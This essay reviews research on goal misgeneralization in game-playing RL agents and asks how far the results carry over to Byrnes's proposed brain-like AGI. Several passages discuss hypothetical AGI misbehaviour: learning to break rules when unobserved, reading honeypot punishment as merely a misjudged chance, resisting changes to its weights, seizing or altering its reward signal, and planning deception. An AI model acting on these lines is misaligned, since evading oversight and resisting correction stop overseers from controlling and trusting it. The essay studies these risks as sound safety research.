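Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible result on this measure, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This version of the proof assumes the agent can see the whole level.

Real adversaries are less thorough than an ideal one. One kind saves levels with high estimated regret and reuses them. A more advanced kind, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. The researchers tested both on two cheese mazes and a version of Keys and Chests, varying the share of available training levels in which the goal and the proxy required different behavior.

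With ordinary training, agents in the corner-cheese maze pursued the proxy unless it differed from the goal in about 10% of levels. With either adversary, a difference in 1% of levels was enough for agents to pursue the goal. When ACCEL was given the exact regret, it worked well in all three games even at the lowest nonzero rate tested, 1 level in 100,000.

The researchers could calculate the exact regret only because the mazes were simple. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current return from its best return so far on that level. With this estimate, the adversary underestimated regret in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely did well by luck when chests were scarce. As a result, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

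The adversary also can't use levels it never receives or creates, and the reward has to be correct in the rare levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as one possible source of levels. That would add a further risk, since a level might appear to have high regret only because the model overestimates the best possible return.

### Learning several possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent work out more than one reward function that fits its experience. Their algorithm, ACE, compares the training levels with images from 50 new levels where the coin has moved and the agent gets no rewards. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for reaching the coin.

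A person can then choose between two images, each showing a situation that one hypothesis scores highly, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen hypothesis. A "prudent" version gets no human help and tries to maximize the average of the two hypotheses' scores.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always goes right | 55.5% |
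| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

ACE's agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent didn't do. But it failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were deaths or how well an agent trained on the true reward would do. ACE is also proprietary, and they tested it on only one game.

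The idea might suit agents that plan with a learned reward predictor. Such an agent could keep several predictors, score each plan with all of them, and ask a person when the predictors disagree. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a similar approach and warns that an agent that waits for all its hypotheses to agree may be too cautious to be useful.

### The nearest tests of agents with world models

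A limited literature search found no experiment that trained DreamerV3, MuZero or a similar agent with a goal and a proxy together and then separated them, though one may exist.

MuZero has already played CoinRun in Anand and colleagues' experiments. But in the standard game the coin is always at the right end, even in the new levels used for testing, so an agent that had learned only to go right could get a high score.

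Two recent papers test new goals, but not proxies. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models can predict what happens when an agent pursues a new goal by combining familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. A varied set of models had difficulty with this. The paper tests the models' predictions, so it doesn't show what an agent would value.

*DreamSAC* (2026) compares a new agent with DreamerV3 on tasks that include reaching for unfamiliar goals with a robot arm. DreamerV3 did worse, but the scores don't show whether it aimed for a different target or aimed for the goal and missed.

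The most direct test would be to train MuZero and DreamerV3 on ordinary CoinRun levels, freeze their weights and move the coin. The experimenter should check the reward predictor, critic and actor separately, since each could have learned something different. MuZero's reward predictor might correctly predict a reward for touching the coin while its critic still gave the highest value to the end wall. The agent would then collect a coin within reach of its search but run past one farther away.

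## How closely these agents match the brain-like design

Moving the coin for MuZero and DreamerV3 would show what those two agents value. How far the result would apply to a brain-like AGI depends on how similar its design is to theirs.

Byrnes places the human brain and MuZero in the broad category of model-based reinforcement learning, but he thinks the brain's algorithm differs from every published one. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls brain-like AGI a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. He has declined to describe all the differences he sees because he doesn't want to speed up risky technology.

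Byrnes still uses MuZero as evidence against some people's hope that training will favor a simple rule, such as "follow the rules", over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He says that MuZero's value function can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue, so a much more capable agent could surely learn an exception for not getting caught.

### One critic or many Thought Assessors

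MuZero and DreamerV3 each have one critic, while Byrnes's design has many Thought Assessors, whose outputs the Steering Subsystem combines.

Suppose a robot gets rewards for charging and for exploring. A single critic might give a plan to visit a lamp a value of 0.9. Two critics might give it 0.1 for charging and 0.8 for exploring, which would show the designers why the plan scored well. If they halved the weight on exploring, the score would immediately fall to 0.5. Byrnes gives the human example of feeling very sick, when even the thought of planning to eat cake becomes unpleasant.

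Existing agents look harder to monitor and redirect than a brain-like system would be. But a brain-like system's separate critics wouldn't expose every mistake. If the charging critic had wrongly learned to value lamps, it would rate the lamp as good for charging. An AGI might also try to stop people from changing the weights. And the difference isn't fundamental, since any actor-critic agent could have several critics, as Byrnes notes.

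### Search or a trained actor

Byrnes thinks people and other animals often make decisions by comparing one thought with the next. He imagines a fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork, it thinks of going to the reef instead. If that thought scores better, it replaces the old one and the fish turns. Otherwise, the old thought returns and the fish keeps swimming home.

MuZero also compares options before it acts, whereas DreamerV3's actor chooses without using its critic. But MuZero searches over single moves, and "going to the reef" is a whole course of action. The Thought Generator also learns from reward which thoughts to produce, so a brain-like system would have habits as well as search.

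DreamerV3's actor can keep following a habit that its critic no longer rates highly. This can make DreamerV3 look worse than a brain-like system, which could change course sooner. But the actor also can't search for a new plan that a faulty critic overrates, which makes DreamerV3 look better. MuZero looks better for a similar reason, because its policy prior steers it away from unfamiliar plans. These advantages probably matter more for safety than the disadvantage, because an AGI would lose them if it had to solve new problems.

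### A model shaped by reward or by prediction

In Byrnes's account, the brain's world model learns mainly by predicting sensory input. If a ball bounces unexpectedly, the model changes, whether or not the bounce brought any reward.

MuZero's model learns only to predict rewards, values and its own search results, so it can merge a lamp and a dock into one feature. A brain-like model would tend to keep them separate because they look different, so MuZero seems a worse match for the brain-like design in this respect.

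The comparison is less clear for DreamerV3, which learns from both images and rewards. Reconstructing images helps it represent things that don't affect reward, but can leave too little capacity for small things that do. A brain-like model might have the same problem, unless something like human attention kept it focused on what mattered.

### Building a world model before learning the task

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) came closer to Byrnes's design by preventing task rewards from shaping the world model. They modified DreamerV3 so that one actor and critic explored for intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes for itself. For example, it might reward itself for finding events it predicts badly. The world model learned from the resulting experience.

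Meanwhile, a separate reward predictor learned to predict the task's rewards from the latent state. A second actor and critic used those predictions to learn the task in imagined rollouts. The program blocked the reward predictor's training signal from reaching the world model, so the predictor could use only what the latent state already contained. The intrinsic rewards affected the world model only by changing what the agent experienced.

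The researchers compared 24 kinds of intrinsic reward from three families. Curiosity rewards are higher for events that the agent predicts badly or is uncertain about. Entropy rewards are higher for situations the agent has rarely visited, and competency rewards are higher for behavior whose results are easy to tell apart. The researchers also compared DreamerV3's image reconstruction with two ways of training the latent state without reconstruction.

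The researchers first tested the agents before any practice aimed at the task. On 25 simulated control tasks, where the agents received body measurements instead of images, many matched an agent trained on the task reward from the start. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. Curiosity methods did best overall. Reconstruction generally worked best with images, but the tests didn't include added distracting backgrounds.

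A second experiment measured how quickly the agents could learn a task afterward. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the reward predictor, actor and critic with untrained ones. They trained the new components briefly in the frozen world model, then unfroze it and let the agent practice, so task rewards could now shape the world model too.

After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the best agent had already explored for 5 million steps, which reduced the practice it needed on the task but not its total experience.

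More imagined training before this practice sometimes hurt later learning. In a simulated walking task, it improved both the agents' initial scores and their later learning. In Craftax, however, increasing updates from 5,000 to 50,000 raised initial scores but made later learning worse. With 500,000 updates, the initial advantage disappeared and later learning was even worse.

Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicts familiar situations well but not the steps needed for further progress, and that extra training therefore ties the policy more closely to situations the model already predicts well. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is cleaner than comparisons with the longest condition, because in that condition the actor and critic had trained alongside the world model during exploration instead of starting from scratch in a frozen one.

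This setup resembles Byrnes's proposal because the agent forms its concepts by prediction, and a separate part then learns which of them predict reward. The agent also has a curiosity drive and separate critics for curiosity and the task. The results show that an agent can sometimes learn good behavior in a world model that task rewards didn't shape.

These experiments don't show which concepts gained value, because the researchers measured only scores. But the design could allow a much cleaner test of whether agents learn to value proxies. An agent could first explore rooms where lamps and docks appeared separately, and probes could confirm that its latent state distinguished them. The reward predictor and critic would then train only in rooms where the two appeared together. If the agent later preferred lamps to docks, the reason couldn't be that it lacked separate concepts for them.

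### A few concepts or many

Game agents need to represent only a few things, such as a ball and two paddles, whereas a brain-like AGI would have concepts for people, laws, computers and perhaps its own reward signal.

That could change how it responds to punishment. Developers can test an AI with honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that they secretly monitor. If the AI takes one, they can punish it and hope it learns to dislike breaking rules. Byrnes compares this with punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner still wants to leave, and will probably go if a riot leaves the front door open.

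Byrnes argues that an AGI would have separate concepts for getting caught breaking a rule and getting away with it. After falling for a honeypot, it would conclude that it had misjudged the opportunity. An agent that couldn't tell the two apart would have to give them the same value, so punishment would make it avoid both. Existing agents therefore look better behaved than a brain-like AGI would. They also can't want to seize their reward signal if they have no concept of it.

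However, having few concepts makes these agents look worse in one respect. A richer model is more likely to include concepts the designers care about, such as honesty or kindness, though an AGI wouldn't necessarily value them.

### Training that stops or learning that continues

Most tests of goal misgeneralization freeze the agent's weights, but Byrnes expects that an agent would correct most such mistakes if it kept learning. Frozen agents therefore look worse in these cases than a brain-like system would.

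Byrnes makes two exceptions. An agent can't learn from its mistake in time if the action is irreversible, as when the tree-cutting agent destroyed its own supply of trees. It also can't correct a low estimate of something it deliberately avoids. An AGI could do far more irreversible things than a game agent, including changing its own reward function, so existing agents look better in these cases than an AGI would.

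Continued learning could also teach an AGI to exploit flaws in its reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers whether designers should stop updating its desires at some point. That might prevent it from learning to want to exploit the flaws, but it would also preserve any mistakes already in its values, and he doesn't offer a neat solution. If designers did stop the updates, experiments on frozen agents would be more relevant to the finished system.

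### Rewards for behavior or for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as a reward for winning at chess does. He expects such rewards to miss some bad behavior, so an AGI would learn that breaking rules is fine when it can get away with it.

He thinks human social instincts work differently. A person can feel distress just from believing that someone is suffering. In an AGI, the Thought Assessors could supply information about the current thought to the reward function, which might then penalize a plan to deceive people before the AGI acted on it.

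Existing agents would look worse than the brain-like system if designers made such rewards work, but with ordinary rewards they look better because they are too limited to plan an elaborate deception. Curiosity rewards do depend on the agent's internal predictions, but *The technical alignment problem* describes them as making safety harder, since an AGI might satisfy its curiosity instead of doing what its designers wanted. Keller and colleagues trained a separate exploration policy on curiosity rewards, so their task scores don't measure that danger.

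### Agents without an explicit world model

The clearest experiments on goals and proxies used PPO agents, which have no separate world model but might have learned one anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model.

Their theorem covers agents that receive a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with:

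error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 parts. The same limit holds for an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate if its goals have up to 501 parts. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the perfect agent's error could be as large as 0.02, which is twice P.

In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 60% of the time, and a robot can choose which of two results to aim for in ten presses. If the choice is between at most five openings and at least six, a perfect robot picks at least six. If it is between at most six and at least seven, it picks at most six. We can infer from these two choices that the door opens about 60% of the time, even if we can't inspect the robot's network.

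Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But a second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model.

The CoinRun and maze agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. Each learned one task and can't take instructions, so its success doesn't show that it could achieve many different goals. CoinRun also shows only part of each level at a time, while the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state.

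More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent is competent at the goals it is given, and goal misgeneralization undermines that competence. Suppose designers tell a robot to go to a dock, but it always goes to a lamp in another room. Its failure rate for that goal is 1, so if that goal is among those the theorem requires, the bound guarantees nothing. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with that model or attaches values to the model's concepts.

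The theorem therefore doesn't make results from PPO agents evidence for Byrnes's claim that an agent can value only what its world model represents. Those results are still relevant to his claim that many values can fit the same rewards, because that claim doesn't depend on the agent having a world model. The theorem does give a reason to study values in world models even if AGI has a different design, because a sufficiently general agent would have to learn a world model anyway.

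### Whether small agents are too different from AGI

Much of the case against relying on game agents comes from Byrnes's own arguments. He objected to Pope and Belrose using evidence from language models. If the brain's algorithm also differs from every published one, a critic could raise the same objection to evidence from MuZero and DreamerV3.

Byrnes also argues that, given a flawed reward, a weak learning algorithm might produce something useless but harmless, like a chatbot repeating the word "bean", while a powerful one might intelligently pursue a strange goal. Many failures of game agents look like the harmless kind. DreamerV3 lost at Pong after about two hours of play, but an AGI able to run a company would presumably be able to track the ball. The most serious dangers also depend on knowledge that game agents lack, such as knowing that people could shut them down.

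This is a strong objection to using game agents to estimate how often an AGI would learn the wrong values. It applies less to problems that any learner would face, however intelligent, such as rewards that fit both the intended goal and a proxy, or a tendency to select plans whose scores are too high. An AGI might work out from other knowledge which goal the designers meant, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt that goal.

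Greater skill doesn't always remove errors, as KataGo's losses to a novice-level adversary showed. But KataGo's skill is narrow, and broader knowledge might have helped it recognize the trap.

In his Pac-Man example, Byrnes reasons from a weak agent to a stronger one. If MuZero can learn a value with an exception, a more capable agent of the same kind probably can too. But a small agent's failure to learn something doesn't show that a more capable one would also fail, because the small agent might have failed only because of its size.

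Researchers could test the objection by training the same kind of agent at several sizes, with increasingly varied experience, and separating the goal from the proxy only after training. If larger agents with more concepts then chose the goal more often, the failures of small agents would be a poor guide to AGI. If they pursued the proxy just as often and more skillfully, those failures would be harder to dismiss.
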